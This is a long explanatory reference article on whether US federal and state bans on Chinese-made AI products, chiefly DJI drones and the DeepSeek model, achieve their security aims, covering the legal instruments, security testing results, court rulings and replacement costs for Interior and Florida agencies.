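# Do government bans on foreign-made AI products achieve their security aims?

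## What the bans are meant to do and how to judge them

Since the late 2010s, several governments, most prominently the United States, have banned foreign technology on security grounds. The bans first covered telephone network equipment and surveillance cameras, then drones, and since 2025 AI models. Nearly all the products come from Chinese companies. Officials give much the same reason for each ban, that a rival state could use the product to spy, do damage, or gain leverage over people who depend on it. Whether the bans reduce those dangers is a separate question.

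It is hard to find out whether a ban has prevented harm, because governments classify much of the evidence and an attack that never happened leaves no trace. In *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Harrell (2025) noted that US officials have generally not disclosed specific cases of China using its software or connected devices to do harm. He also checked a public list of major cyber incidents since 2006 and found none that clearly involved Beijing relying on a big international Chinese technology company. This doesn't show that the products are safe, because victims and governments keep many details of hacks secret and Beijing has a reason to hold back. If one company were exposed, Chinese firms could lose their foreign markets, so the state might wait until the products are deeply embedded and hard to remove.

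Drones and smart cameras count as AI products because they rely heavily on software trained on images. Modern drones use it to avoid obstacles and follow moving targets on their own, and smart cameras use it to detect people and sometimes to match faces or number plates. Most telecom equipment does not qualify, but it is the longest-running precedent for these bans. Harrell recounts that as early as 2010, the US commerce secretary called the head of the mobile carrier Sprint to urge him not to consider a bid from the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

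### Five dangers

The most familiar worry is that data leaves the country. A drone films the sites it flies over, and a hosted service (an AI model reached through its maker's app, website or programming interface) sends whatever the user types to the maker's servers. The concern rests mainly on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges companies and citizens to assist intelligence work. Harrell reads it as apparently authorising the state to compel its firms to help.

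Remote disabling or sabotage requires a live connection, but it may require no data. A maker that can send a routine software update can also send a harmful one. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike caused losses that Harrell puts at between $5 billion and $10 billion, which shows how much damage a harmful update could do. Fear of remote sabotage also lay behind a 2024 US proposal to ban Chinese internet-connected cars. *America Needs Clear Standards for China Tech Decoupling* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, endorsed the concern that Beijing could hijack such cars.

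Insecure design is a different problem, because any attacker can exploit a badly built product, whatever its maker intends. British inspectors who examined Huawei's code complained mostly of poor software engineering that raised the risk to the country's phone networks. Origin still matters a little, because Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report a security flaw to a ministry within 48 hours of discovering it. State hackers could therefore learn of the flaw before customers have a fix.

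AI models can produce slanted or manipulated output. Harrell describes an earlier version of this danger in the US government's case against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Officials said China could use the app's ranking algorithm to interfere in American politics. A user who asks a language model for a summary or computer code cannot easily tell what the model left out or added. Keeping users' data local does not prevent slanted output. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers, can work without sending anything to its maker, but its answers still reflect any slant or manipulation introduced in training.

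A rival state can exploit dependence on its supply without hacking, by stopping deliveries or threatening to. Harrell imagines an American company that keeps quiet on political subjects because it relies on Chinese software for vital systems. Beijing has the same worry about American products. It restricted the use of chips from the US maker Micron in 2023, and in 2024 it announced plans to phase Intel and AMD processors out of government computers.

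### Four kinds of ban and three American instruments

A ban on buying stops new purchases but lets old equipment run until it wears out. A ban on use forbids people to operate the product in certain places or on certain devices. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a state governor's order from early 2025 that barred the Chinese AI model DeepSeek from state-issued devices and state-run wireless networks. A ban on market approval prevents new products from being sold to anyone. A removal order requires that products already installed be taken out.

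Exposure is the number of banned products in use together with the data or functions they can reach. A ban on buying lowers exposure slowly and cheaply, while a removal order lowers it fast but brings forward the whole substitution cost, meaning the money, time and lost capability of replacing the product.

The United States relies mainly on three instruments. One is Section 889 of a 2018 defence law, which names five Chinese makers: Huawei and ZTE, which build telecom equipment, Hytera, which makes radios, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. According to *Section 889 Policies*, a summary on the government's purchasing website, Part A has barred federal agencies from buying the equipment since August 2019, and Part B has barred them since August 2020 from contracting with firms that use it as a substantial or essential part of any system. Under the contract clause for Part B, the Federal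 Acquisition Regulation's *52.204-25*, a firm's use counts even when it is unrelated to federal work, so a company with one small government contract has to check its own offices for the equipment. The clause exempts equipment that can neither route user data nor make it visible. Recipients of federal grants may not buy the equipment either, as the Election Assistance Commission's *What is Section 889 of the FY 2019 NDAA?* (2022) explains. Households and businesses that receive no federal money can still use all of it.

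The Covered List affects those private buyers by restricting what companies can sell. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecoms, must approve almost anything that emits radio energy before it goes on sale. In effect, that means all electronic devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Bans Untrustworthy Communications Equipment from the U.S. Market* (2022). The FCC can therefore control which cameras and drones are sold in the US. Equipment on the list cannot get approval, so nobody may import or market it, and phone companies may not spend FCC subsidies on it. The FCC does not choose the entries; it takes them from security agencies and other bodies that the law specifies. Devices that people already own stay legal to use.

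Until December 2025, every entry on the FCC's list named a maker or provider. The FCC then added drones produced in any foreign country, and did the same for routers in March 2026. These additions stretch the idea of a country-of-origin ban, which depends on where a product or its maker comes from and not on how the product performs in a security test. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the drone entry does not distinguish allies from adversaries and covers drones that American companies make abroad. Moving production to the United States would not exempt DJI or Autel, the two Chinese drone makers the entry names.

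Supply chain exclusion orders come from a third law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A council of security and purchasing officials recommends an order, which the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Pentagon and national security systems, or the Director of National Intelligence for the spy agencies. An order can stop purchases, require removal, or both. The U.S. Code's *Public Contracts* title sets conditions for these orders that the Covered List lacks. The council must discuss less intrusive measures and explain why they were not reasonably available, the company gets 30 days to object, and foreign ownership alone is not sufficient grounds.

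Outsiders can seldom check how well officials meet those conditions. The intelligence director's office issued the first public order in September 2025, excluding the software company Acronis, and the National Law Review noted that the order gave no reason. The July 2026 order against DeepSeek covers civilian agencies, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). These orders apply to contractors only in their work on the federal contract itself, a much narrower duty than Part B of Section 889 imposes. Contractors must check a government website for new orders every three months and make a "reasonable inquiry" into their own supplies. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), that inquiry need not include an audit.

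### A yardstick

Counting removed units is the obvious way to judge a ban, and it can mislead badly. The following measure is this reference's own, and rough:

net gain = a × r × (1 − s)

Here a is the share of the attacker's access that ran through the banned product, r is the share of units actually removed, and s is the share of the lost access that the attacker regained by another route. The result is the share of the attacker's total access that the ban permanently took away.

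In an invented example, a fifth of a foreign intelligence service's access to government buildings ran through one make of camera (a = 0.2), agencies removed nine in ten of those cameras (r = 0.9), and the service regained half of its lost access by ordinary hacking (s = 0.5). The net gain is 0.2 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.09, or 9%. Removing the last tenth of the cameras, probably the most expensive tenth, would raise it only to 10%. With nine in ten removed, the gain would be 18% if the service found no other way in. If the cameras had provided four fifths of its access instead of one fifth, the gain would be 36%, with the same removal and hacking. The gain can never exceed a. In this example, raising a by one percentage point adds four and a half times as much to the gain as raising r by one point, but r is the only one of the three that an outsider can normally count.

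The American telecom record shows why a and s matter. Washington took steps in the late 2010s to limit Chinese equipment in US networks, but Harrell writes that Chinese hackers got into those networks over the following years and reached the communications of senior officials. The breach counts toward s if the hackers took that route because the ban had closed another, and it was never part of a if they would have taken it regardless, so the ban gets no credit in either case.

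Each danger needs its own estimates of a and s. For data leaving the country, a is often low and s high, because spies have many ways to collect data. Switching off every unit of a widely used device at once is harder to do by other means, so a ban may achieve more against sabotage than against spying. For dependence, a is the rival's share of supply, and s is the share of the replacement that still relies on the rival's parts. Because Beijing may be holding back, a should describe the access an attacker could use in a crisis, which may be far more than it has used so far.

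The formula is flawed because it treats a camera in a car park the same as one outside a minister's office and ignores substitution cost, which has to be considered alongside the result. Nobody outside the intelligence services can put firm values on a or s, but arguments about a ban are usually about one of them.

### Origin or technical standard

Simeon Gilding makes the best case for origin bans in The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020). His team at the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, wrote pages of technical controls meant to let Chinese suppliers into the country's 5G mobile networks safely, but could not make them work. The team then asked what they could do if they had the power that Chinese law gives Beijing over a supplier, and whether anyone could stop them. They concluded that they could do a great deal without detection, and that by the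 time anybody noticed, the target country would have spent billions on the equipment.

Inspection did not reassure him, because a network is always "one update away from being owned" and the code inspectors read may not be the code that is running. He also did not think operators could confine a risky supplier to the outer edge of a network, since mature 5G spreads sensitive functions throughout it. He objected to the Chinese state's power over Huawei and said his concerns were not about the company or the quality of its products.

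This is the judgement of people who knew how attackers work, and it describes no actual intrusion. In terms of the yardstick, Gilding claimed that a is high and s is low. A supplier under legal compulsion gives an attacker access for almost no effort, while he thought ordinary hacking was getting harder and defenders had the advantage at the high end. The later break-ins to American phone networks count against his claim that s is low.

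The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, opposed banning drones by country of origin. Its *Country-of-Origin Approach to Drones Won't Address National Security Concerns* argues that origin does not determine security, since a Chinese drone may be secure and an American one may not be, and that a ban can therefore create false confidence in the replacement. ITIF preferred a mandatory security policy for every drone the government buys, encrypted links, monitoring of network traffic, and aircraft that send nothing to the manufacturer and stay off the internet in flight. It also objected that the 2020 proposals banned drones first and ordered a study of the effects afterwards. Harrell takes a middle position, reserving bans for high-risk products and using audits, encryption and local data storage for the rest. He also complains that the Covered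 List does not appear to follow any published criteria for risk.

The two camps are closer than they look, since ITIF accepted the ban on Huawei in 5G networks. Much of the difference depends on whether the product needs a continuing connection to its maker. A phone network does, because the supplier maintains it for years. A drone can map a site without connecting to its manufacturer, and an open-weight model can run on a computer cut off from the internet, so a buyer can test either product against a standard and then monitor whether it still complies. A federal department can reasonably be expected to do that testing and monitoring, but it is a lot to ask of a small police force. Technical standards are well suited to fixing insecure design and can do much to limit data leaving the country, but they don't reduce dependence on a rival, because even a perfectly secure product would still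 come from the rival's factory.

An origin rule is harder to enforce than it looks, because reading the label is not enough. A banned maker's product, or a near copy of it, can be sold under another company's name, which is called relabelling, and the banned maker's parts can be used inside another company's device. The FCC has had to address both. In October 2025 it refused approval to devices containing a listed maker's radio modules. In July 2026, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) extended the refusal to any of that maker's hardware parts that carry logic, and opened a consultation on relabelled goods and on making manufacturers list the components of their products. Checking such a list takes much the same technical work that a security standard would have required.

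## DJI drones in US federal agencies

DJI, a Shenzhen company founded in 2006, dominates the market for small drones. The presenter of the WBUR radio programme *Are Chinese commercial drones a threat to national security?* put its share of US sales at 75%. Federal agencies bought the drones too because they were cheap and easy to learn to fly, but the government then spent eight years removing them from use.

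The Army acted first, ordering its units in August 2017 to stop flying DJI drones, delete the company's apps, and remove the batteries and memory cards. The order cited an Army laboratory study and a Navy memorandum about DJI's weaknesses but described neither. In 2018 the Pentagon halted the use of all off-the-shelf drones, and in December 2019 Congress barred it from buying Chinese ones.

The Department of the Interior had the largest drone fleet outside the Pentagon. On 30 October 2019, its leaders emailed its bureaus to stop all non-emergency flights. According to *Federal Lands* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, a formal order in January 2020 applied the halt to drones that came from companies in adversary countries or contained certain parts from them, such as those that store or transmit data. These criteria covered every drone Interior owned. In Interior's *Secretary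 Bernhardt Signs Order Grounding Interior's Drone Fleet for Non-Emergency Operations* (2020), a spokeswoman said the department had to ensure that its technology did not compromise national security. The order was also meant to help build up American drone production.

Crews could still fly to fight or prevent wildfires, search for missing people and respond to emergencies. In March 2021 Interior widened the exception to include flights that assess natural hazards such as floods and volcanoes. In October 2022 it let the bureaus fly the drones they already owned for any purpose again, but it kept the ban on buying more.

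Congress then extended the policy to the whole government with the American Security Drone Act, which President Biden signed in December 2023 as part of the annual defence law. The act bars federal agencies from buying drones made by Chinese and certain other foreign companies until December 2028. Since December 2025 it has also barred them from flying the ones they own. As Magill (2024) explained in *Controversy Surrounding Data Security of Chinese-made Drones Sparks Intense Debate*, state and local governments may not spend federal grants on such drones. This restriction also took effect in December 2025 and mainly affects police and fire departments. Agencies can still use the drones for wildfires and search and rescue if they consult the Department of Homeland Security first. The Interior Department used that exemption in February 2024.

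### What the testers found

Officials have mainly worried that DJI's drones send pictures and flight records to China. Several teams have looked for such transmissions, and their results depend heavily on which version of the product they tested.

The Interior Department wanted to control any data sent to a drone's manufacturer, which few consumer drones allowed. It therefore worked with DJI on a Government Edition of the small Mavic Pro and the larger Matrice 600 Pro, and made 2,245 test flights over 15 months. Winter (2019), writing on a personal blog, highlighted two passages from the resulting test report. According to these passages, some ordinary drones automatically collected flight and camera data and often shared it with the manufacturer through its apps, and even the Government Edition contacted dji.com. Such contact reveals the device's network address to DJI's server but does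 not necessarily include pictures.

Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) hired the Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory to examine four of Interior's drones, including both Government Edition models, according to a letter from the Department of the Interior (2021) to the White House science office. The laboratory reported in October 2019 that there were "no major areas of concern related to data leakage", though the testers called their work a "limited-scope analysis", according to Defense Daily. NASA and an American company, Drone Amplified, separately reached the same conclusion, but Drone Amplified had an interest in the answer because it made a fire-starting device that the Matrice 600 carried. Interior had also asked the Pentagon to help with the testing, but the Pentagon replied that it had other priorities. Interior grounded its fleet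 in the same month that the laboratory reported.

The Idaho result covers only special software that Interior used under tight rules. No drone could connect to the department's network, staff carried the data to computers by hand, and nobody could install an update until the aviation office had tested it. The same limit applies to a 2021 Pentagon report that DJI cites. According to DJI's *Get The Facts*, that report found "no malicious code or intent" in the DJI software that Interior used. The Pentagon responded in July 2021 that the report's release was unauthorized and that it still considered DJI's products a potential threat.

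DJI's ordinary products did worse when outsiders analysed them. In July 2020 the French security firm Synacktiv published an analysis of DJI GO 4, the Android app that many owners used to fly their drones. A defence and public-safety technology company paid for the work and hired a second firm, GRIMM, to check the results. The app could download and install new code without going through Google's app store, so DJI could change the software on a customer's phone without Google's checks. Older versions also contained another company's code that collected identifying numbers from the phone. DJI replied that the update function stopped people from using hacked copies of the app to get round its flight restrictions. Neither firm reported that DJI had installed anything harmful.

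In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, Schiller and colleagues (2023), university researchers in Germany, studied a radio signal that DJI drones use to broadcast their own position and their pilot's, so that the authorities can find them. DJI had not encrypted the signal, so anyone with suitable radio equipment could locate the pilot. The team also fed malformed data to several DJI models and found 16 flaws. An attacker could trigger 14 of them through the pilot's phone and crash the drone in mid-flight. DJI fixed the flaws before the paper came out. The flaws resulted from insecure design and are poor evidence of a plot by Beijing, but they count against DJI's claim that its products are secure.

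DJI paid for the test with the most favourable results. For *DJI Security Assessment* (2026), the American security firm OnDefend tested two Air 3S consumer drones and two Matrice 4E professional drones from October 2025 to March 2026. It bought the consumer drones without telling DJI and took the professional ones from a dealer's existing stock, which made it hard for DJI to supply specially prepared samples. The testers captured network traffic, dismantled the aircraft, scanned for unexplained radio signals and tried to hijack the controls. They reported ten low risks and none that were medium, high or critical. They saw no data leave the United States and found no backdoors. DJI has since used the findings in its appeal against its place on the FCC's Covered List, according to DroneDJ's *These new security findings could complicate America’s DJI drone ban plans*.

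The American servers that the drones contacted included some associated with Alibaba and Tencent, companies that Beijing can pressure wherever their servers are. DJI offers a Local Data Mode, which is supposed to keep the user's data off the internet. It stopped the flight app from sending any data, but other software on the controller could still go online. OnDefend advised operators who want complete isolation to also switch off the controller's network connection.

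### The update problem

All of these teams tested the software as it was at the time. OnDefend acknowledged that its work could not measure future security, and it recommended a full test of every new version of the hardware and firmware. Its testers found that units shared a default Wi-Fi password, which DJI removed with an update. DJI could deliver a harmful change through the same update channel.

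Harrell, the Carnegie author, made the same point about drones on WBUR. He said DJI may keep data local now, but an update could give the company access to the camera's footage. He also thought someone might take control of a drone remotely.

Owners can try to keep a drone offline. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told the same programme that a customer could fly a drone without ever connecting it to the internet, and move maps and pictures on a memory card. Interior did something similar when it froze the software on its Government Edition aircraft. But a drone without updates also misses security fixes, and the German researchers had found flaws that badly needed fixing. Interior tested each update before installing it, which is sensible for a department with its own aviation office but probably beyond most smaller users.

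Testing has other limits. Nobody outside DJI can see what the company does with data that customers choose to upload, and a few months of testing on four aircraft cannot rule out a hidden function that does nothing until it receives a particular command.

### The official warning

In January 2024 guidance for operators of power lines, pipelines and other critical infrastructure, CISA and the FBI cited China's 2017 intelligence law, its flaw-reporting rule and a 2021 law that tightened state control over data. They reasoned that these laws let Beijing demand whatever a Chinese drone maker held, that an update could add data collection without the owner's knowledge, and that a drone connected to a company's network could give an intruder a way in. They urged operators to buy drones designed to be secure and to consider American ones.

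The agencies described no case in which any of this had happened. Brian Harrell, a former assistant secretary of Homeland Security (not the Carnegie author), said in a statement reported by Magill that "we've seen these drones leak data overseas", but he gave no details. Russell Hedrick, a North Carolina farmer who uses drones on his crops, complained on WBUR that lawmakers only tell him what the drones could do. Faine Greenwood, a drone researcher on the same programme, believed the risk was serious but said there was little research linking drone data to actual harm.

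The argument from Chinese law establishes that Beijing has the power to make DJI cooperate, and no laboratory test can refute that. But it applies equally to every connected product from China, and to a count of walruses as much as a survey of an airbase, so an agency can't use it to judge whether its own drone pictures would be worth demanding.

### DJI's suit against the Pentagon

DJI's lawsuit gave the government a chance to show more of its evidence. Under a provision known as Section 1260H, the Pentagon publishes an annual list of "Chinese military companies". The listing is a judgement about a company's ties to the Chinese state and its defence industry, so a company with perfectly secure drones could still qualify. Listed companies cannot contract with the Pentagon or Homeland Security. Godoy and Freifeld (2026) reported in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s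 blacklist* that a wider ban on the Pentagon buying their products through third parties takes effect in 2027.

The Pentagon first listed DJI in October 2022, and DJI sued two years later. The D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling of 14 August 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), depended on a December 2024 report in which Pentagon officials made two claims about DJI. The first was that DJI knowingly receives state help. Officials disclosed part of their reasoning, which was that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center, a status that 1,636 organisations hold and that brings subsidies and tax breaks. The second was that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and officials blacked out all of their reasoning for it except the heading.

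The district judge, Paul Friedman, upheld the listing in September 2025 without reading the classified version. He relied on the government's court filings and on facts from other parts of the report. The appeals judges held that he could not do that, because a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. Judge Bradley Garcia wrote that there was "no publicly stated rationale" for the claim. Nobody could therefore tell whether the classified passage relied on the facts that the government's lawyers raised in court. The appeals judges declined to read the passage and sent the case back to Friedman, who may read it and decide whether DJI's lawyers can see any of it.

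DJI lost its other three arguments. The court found that the company had no right to advance notice because the listing had not shut it out of its trade. DJI was still the market leader after several years on the list. The court also accepted the Pentagon's inference, drawn from a news article, that DJI was receiving the subsidies that came with its status, and stressed that the law requires little evidence at that step. Finally, the court ruled that the Pentagon did not have to explain why it had left off Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said held the same status.

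DJI told Tom's Hardware (*DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*) that the ruling was a significant step towards correcting "an unjustified designation", but the company remains on the Pentagon's list for now. The Pentagon had already relisted it in June 2026 on new grounds, including an affiliation with the People's Armed Police, a Chinese paramilitary force. The judges said it was unclear whether facts supported the new grounds or whether those grounds would be enough to justify the listing.

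The ruling lets the government keep its evidence secret as long as a judge reads it. It does not help answer the question of leaks, because the redacted section concerns DJI's role in the defence industry. Even a complete victory for DJI would not return its drones to federal use, because the American Security Drone Act covers Chinese drone makers whether or not the Pentagon lists them.

### What Interior gave up

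Interior's 853 drones had cost an average of $2,100 each, less than $2 million in total. DJI had made only 160 of them. The largest group, 480 drones, carried the brand of 3D Robotics, a company in Berkeley, California, and another 178 came from the French firm Parrot. The order grounded the whole fleet because every drone was made in China or contained significant Chinese parts.

The Department of the Interior's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Program 2020 Use Report* records 3,621 drone flights in fiscal year 2020, which began four weeks before the grounding. Officials had expected more than 13,000 that year, up from 11,441 the year before.

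| Flights by fiscal year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management | 3,643 | 1,095 | 972 | 835 | 528 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 1,340 | 192 | 303 | 386 | 689 |
| National Park Service | 588 | 350 | 521 | 715 | 789 |
| Geological Survey | 3,170 | 755 | 964 | 1,594 | 1,649 |
| Total | 8,741 | 2,392 | 2,760 | 3,530 | 3,655 |

The pandemic explains some of the fall, and GAO warned against attributing all of it to the policy. But before the lockdowns began, Interior had already cancelled 19 of its 21 basic pilot courses because of the order. The department had expected 248 new pilots that year and got 24.

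Mapping and wildlife surveys suffered most, because few counted as emergencies. At a refuge in Wisconsin, two employees spent three months on foot monitoring the habitat of an endangered butterfly, and an official said drones would have covered nine times the area. The Park Service lost its long-term data on Kemp's ridley sea turtles, the most endangered sea turtle species, and could not survey the cliff dwellings at Mesa Verde. The Fish and Wildlife Service could not photograph levees and buildings before storms, which made later repairs slower and more expensive. Interior had estimated that drones saved it $15.7 million in 2019.

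The order's effect on firefighting is harder to determine because fire flights were exempt. Interior told the White House that drone support for wildland fire fell by 64% in 2020, but its own use report shows a 21% drop, from 2,389 fire flights to 1,887. The two figures are consistent if the 64% refers to flights per acre burned, since the burned area rose by 117% that year (1,887 ÷ 2,389 ÷ 2.17 ≈ 0.36). Part of the per-acre decline may be unrelated to the order, because a bigger fire doesn't need proportionally more flights.

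The ban on buying did clearer damage. Foresters deliberately burn dry vegetation to leave less fuel for later wildfires, and drones can drop the small fire-starting balls in place of a low-flying helicopter. DroneXL (2020) relayed a *Financial Times* story about a leaked Interior memo, according to which the department had not bought 17 of these systems and had instead used crewed aircraft or skipped the burns. Futurism, summarising press reports of the same memo, said Interior expected to complete only 28% of its planned burns by the end of the year. Helicopter crashes on fire-starting missions had killed six people since 2005.

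Lifting the grounding in October 2022 did not undo its effects. The four bureaus had bought 264 drones in 2019 but only 28 in the next four years combined, while their old ones wore out. The Bureau of Land Management flew drones less in 2023 than in any year of the grounding. Officials told GAO they hesitated to use the wildfire exemption to buy cheaper Chinese drones because Congress might ban those too.

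### What the approved American drones could do

In 2020 the Pentagon published the Blue UAS list of drones cleared for government purchase, which started with five makers. That October, in *Important Update on Secretary's Order 3379 and Blue Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Department of the Interior, 2020), the Interior secretary encouraged his bureaus to try the listed drones and exempted those drones from the special approvals that others needed.

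The Blue drones suited Interior badly. The Pentagon had designed them around an Army requirement for short-range scouting, so each had one ordinary camera and one heat camera that the user could not swap. Interior's own fleet could carry 37 different sensors. After flying one Blue model extensively, Geological Survey pilots recommended against buying it, and Interior cancelled the purchase. The department also asked its bureaus whether a Blue drone would have suited each project they flew under the emergency exemption. Between December 2020 and March 2021, they answered no for all 42 projects, citing the sensors for 31 and cost or availability for 11. The department's undated *DOI UAS Program Myths vs. Facts* is slightly more favorable, estimating that Blue drones could meet the needs of about 20% of the department's missions.

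Both estimates came from an aviation office that wanted its fleet back, but GAO's later audit supports much of its complaint. Interior's average price per drone rose from about $2,600 before the ban to more than $15,000 in 2023. Propellers on some compliant models failed in testing, causing sudden crashes. By April 2024, Interior had received only 46 of the 98 drones it had ordered that fiscal year. However, officials told the auditors that they had found more reliable models by early 2024.

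The approved drones also contained Chinese parts. The Pentagon's industrial report for 2020 examined the parts lists of four American drones that met its requirements and found that some components relied heavily on Chinese suppliers. Buying these drones shifted an agency's dependence on China from the drone maker to the component suppliers.

### A known leak or a possible one

The Army had a reasonable case for its 2017 order against using DJI drones. Soldiers were flying ordinary DJI models, and later Interior Department testing confirmed that some ordinary drones sent data to their manufacturer. A record of where a unit flew and what it filmed is useful to a foreign army. The order therefore stopped a known flow of data to a company, though nobody has shown publicly that the Chinese state ever received the data.

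The Department of the Interior closed a possible data leak when it grounded its drones. It had already excluded ordinary DJI products, and the Idaho laboratory had found no significant leakage from the special versions. The department reported more than 35,000 flights with no identified loss of data, although it may have missed some losses. In May 2021 its own review concluded that its existing safeguards were sufficient.

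Interior's drones also collected little worth stealing. The department classed 99% of its 2020 flights as taking place in harmless settings, mostly public land that anyone may visit and photograph, and it published much of the data. The share of an attacker's access that ran through these drones (a in the earlier yardstick) must therefore have been close to zero, and so must the security gain. The case for caution is stronger for the few sensitive flights, such as dam inspections. Interior had already limited its DJI drones to non-sensitive work, and it could have applied the same rule to the rest of the fleet without grounding the drones its biologists used.

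The order was also poorly targeted. It exempted fire flights, and DJI's Matrice 600 was the best drone for them, so that model made almost half of Interior's flights in 2020. Flights by the Berkeley company's drones fell nearly tenfold. If the concern was that Beijing might disable the fleet with an update, Interior had already prevented that by freezing the software, but it then grounded most of the aircraft itself.

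The order was also meant to build up American production, and Interior's aviation staff suspected this was its real purpose. They pointed out that the department owned 853 drones in a country with 522,000 registered for commercial use, less than 0.2% of the market and far too few to support an industry.

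## State bans on Chinese drones and the cost to police and fire services

Police and fire departments depend on DJI far more than the Interior Department did. Police1's *Leading beyond the DJI drone debate* cites an estimate of roughly 25,000 DJI drones in American public safety agencies, about thirty times Interior's fleet. Crews use drones to search for missing people, watch armed standoffs and check fires for toxic chemicals. *N.J. sheriff's office uses drone to aid in ocean rescue* (Putman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a detective in Ocean County, New Jersey, flew a flotation device to struggling swimmers while rescuers were still on their way.

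Federal law restricts what police and fire departments buy with federal grants, and states can also restrict what they buy with their own money. Tennessee has barred public bodies since July 2023 from buying drones that are not on the federally approved list. Arkansas gave its police until 2027 to phase out Chinese models. Florida told every public agency to stop flying them in 2023, and its experience is the best evidence of what a sudden ban costs.

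### Florida's rule

The ban grew out of a 2021 law that widened first responders' use of drones. The law also required the state's Department of Management Services to publish a list of approved makers and gave agencies until 1 January 2023 to stop flying drones from any others. News4Jax (2023) lists the five approved makers as the American firms Skydio, Teal, Altavian and Vantage Robotics and the French firm Parrot. The Pentagon's first Blue UAS list had the same five.

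On 5 April 2023 the department replaced its list with a broader rule. Agencies may no longer buy or use drones from makers in a "foreign country of concern", which includes China, and the drones they do fly must meet minimum security standards, including limits on connecting to the internet, according to GCN (2023). A Florida police force that kept a DJI drone permanently offline would still break the rule, because its maker is Chinese. The rule applies to cities and counties as well as the state, and also covers mosquito control districts, according to the Miami Herald.

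OFFICER Magazine's *Compromised Air Space* lists the drones some Florida agencies had to ground. The Broward County sheriff lost 63, Collier County lost all 31 of its drones and Tampa's police lost all seven. Hillsborough County kept one of its 16, and Orange County kept six of its 25. Lawmakers refused to let departments fly their old drones until they wore out. Bills to move the deadline to July 2026, summarised in the Florida League of Cities' *Governmental Agency Drone Use* (2023), did not change that.

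### What the replacements cost

The equipment lost to the rule was probably worth a small fraction of the $200 million that critics usually cite. That figure is an estimate by Tom Wright, a Republican state senator who sponsored the 2021 law and then turned against the ban, and it can't be the value of the aircraft alone. Broward's 63 drones were worth $300,000, or about $4,800 each. At that price, $200 million would buy 42,000 drones, far more than all the country's public safety agencies combined are estimated to have. Even at Collier's average of about $16,000, it would buy 12,400. Wright may have also counted training, software and other spending.

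The replacement bill was still heavy for individual agencies. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site that strongly opposes the ban, gives prices for two drones that police commonly fly. DJI's Matrice 30T carries a heat camera and costs between $11,656 and $13,481. The Skydio X10, the main American alternative, starts at $16,000 to $20,000 and needs a software subscription of $1,499 to $2,999 a year for features that DJI includes. If a department keeps the drone for five years, the comparison looks like this:

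| | DJI Matrice 30T | Skydio X10 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | $11,656–13,481 | $16,000–20,000 |
| Five years of software | included | $7,495–14,995 |
| Total | $11,656–13,481 | $23,495–34,995 |

The American drone therefore costs 1.7 to 3 times as much. The gap is wider for departments that had used small, cheap DJI models. Seminole County's fire department paid $10,000 to $15,000 for each replacement, compared with about $2,500 for a DJI drone, though some of the extra money presumably bought a better aircraft.

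The Jacksonville sheriff's office gave up its fleet of 20 drones and received half a million dollars from the state for 19 replacements, according to Action News Jax. That is about $26,300 for each new drone. At that price, replacing all 63 of Broward's drones, which had been worth $300,000, would cost $1.66 million. DroneXL reports that Broward replaced them with three.

The state's money came late and with conditions. The legislature set aside $25 million in 2023, but in the first year grants covered only the old drone's current value. For a used DJI model, that was a small part of the price of a new Skydio. In 2024 lawmakers raised the grants to cover the replacement cost, up to $25,000 per drone, and topped up the earlier grants. By then, fire departments, which were excluded at first, could also apply.

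To qualify for Florida's drone replacement program, an agency had to hand in a working drone that was not near the end of its life, with proof of purchase, which ruled out donated drones. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement, which ran the program, told agencies in its *Drone Replacement Program FAQs* (2024) to surrender only the airframe and keep the controllers and batteries. Many agencies would have had no further use for these. Miami-Dade's fire service had grounded 41 drones, according to DroneXL. In December 2024, Miami-Dade County's *Resolution No. R-1065-24* (2024) approved an application to replace two of them.

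Agencies had claimed all $25 million by 15 October 2025, according to FDLE's *FY25-26 Drone Replacement Program* (2025). At $25,000 apiece, that pays for about 1,000 drones. DroneXL's *Florida's Costly Transition to American-Made Drones* put the number needing replacement at more than 500, so the fund was probably large enough for much of the police fleet. Agencies' main financial complaint should be about the first year or two, when they had neither their old drones nor enough money for new ones.

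### What officers told the legislature

In March 2023 police officers testified about the approved drones before a Florida Senate committee. Sergeant David Cruz of the Orlando police said his department had lost five drones from two approved makers in about a year and a half, after losing none in five years with DJI. DroneXL attributes almost the same words to Colonel Robert Allen of the Palm Beach County sheriff's office, so the site may well have reported one count twice.

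It is unlikely that all five losses fell in the American period by chance, although five is a small sample and Cruz gave neither the number of drones nor the number of flights. If both kinds of drone were equally reliable and the department flew about as much each year, this would happen roughly once in 1,500 times, since (1.5 ÷ 6.5)⁵ ≈ 0.00065. Unfamiliar controls might explain some of the crashes. Officers with bad experiences were also more likely to testify than officers who had no trouble.

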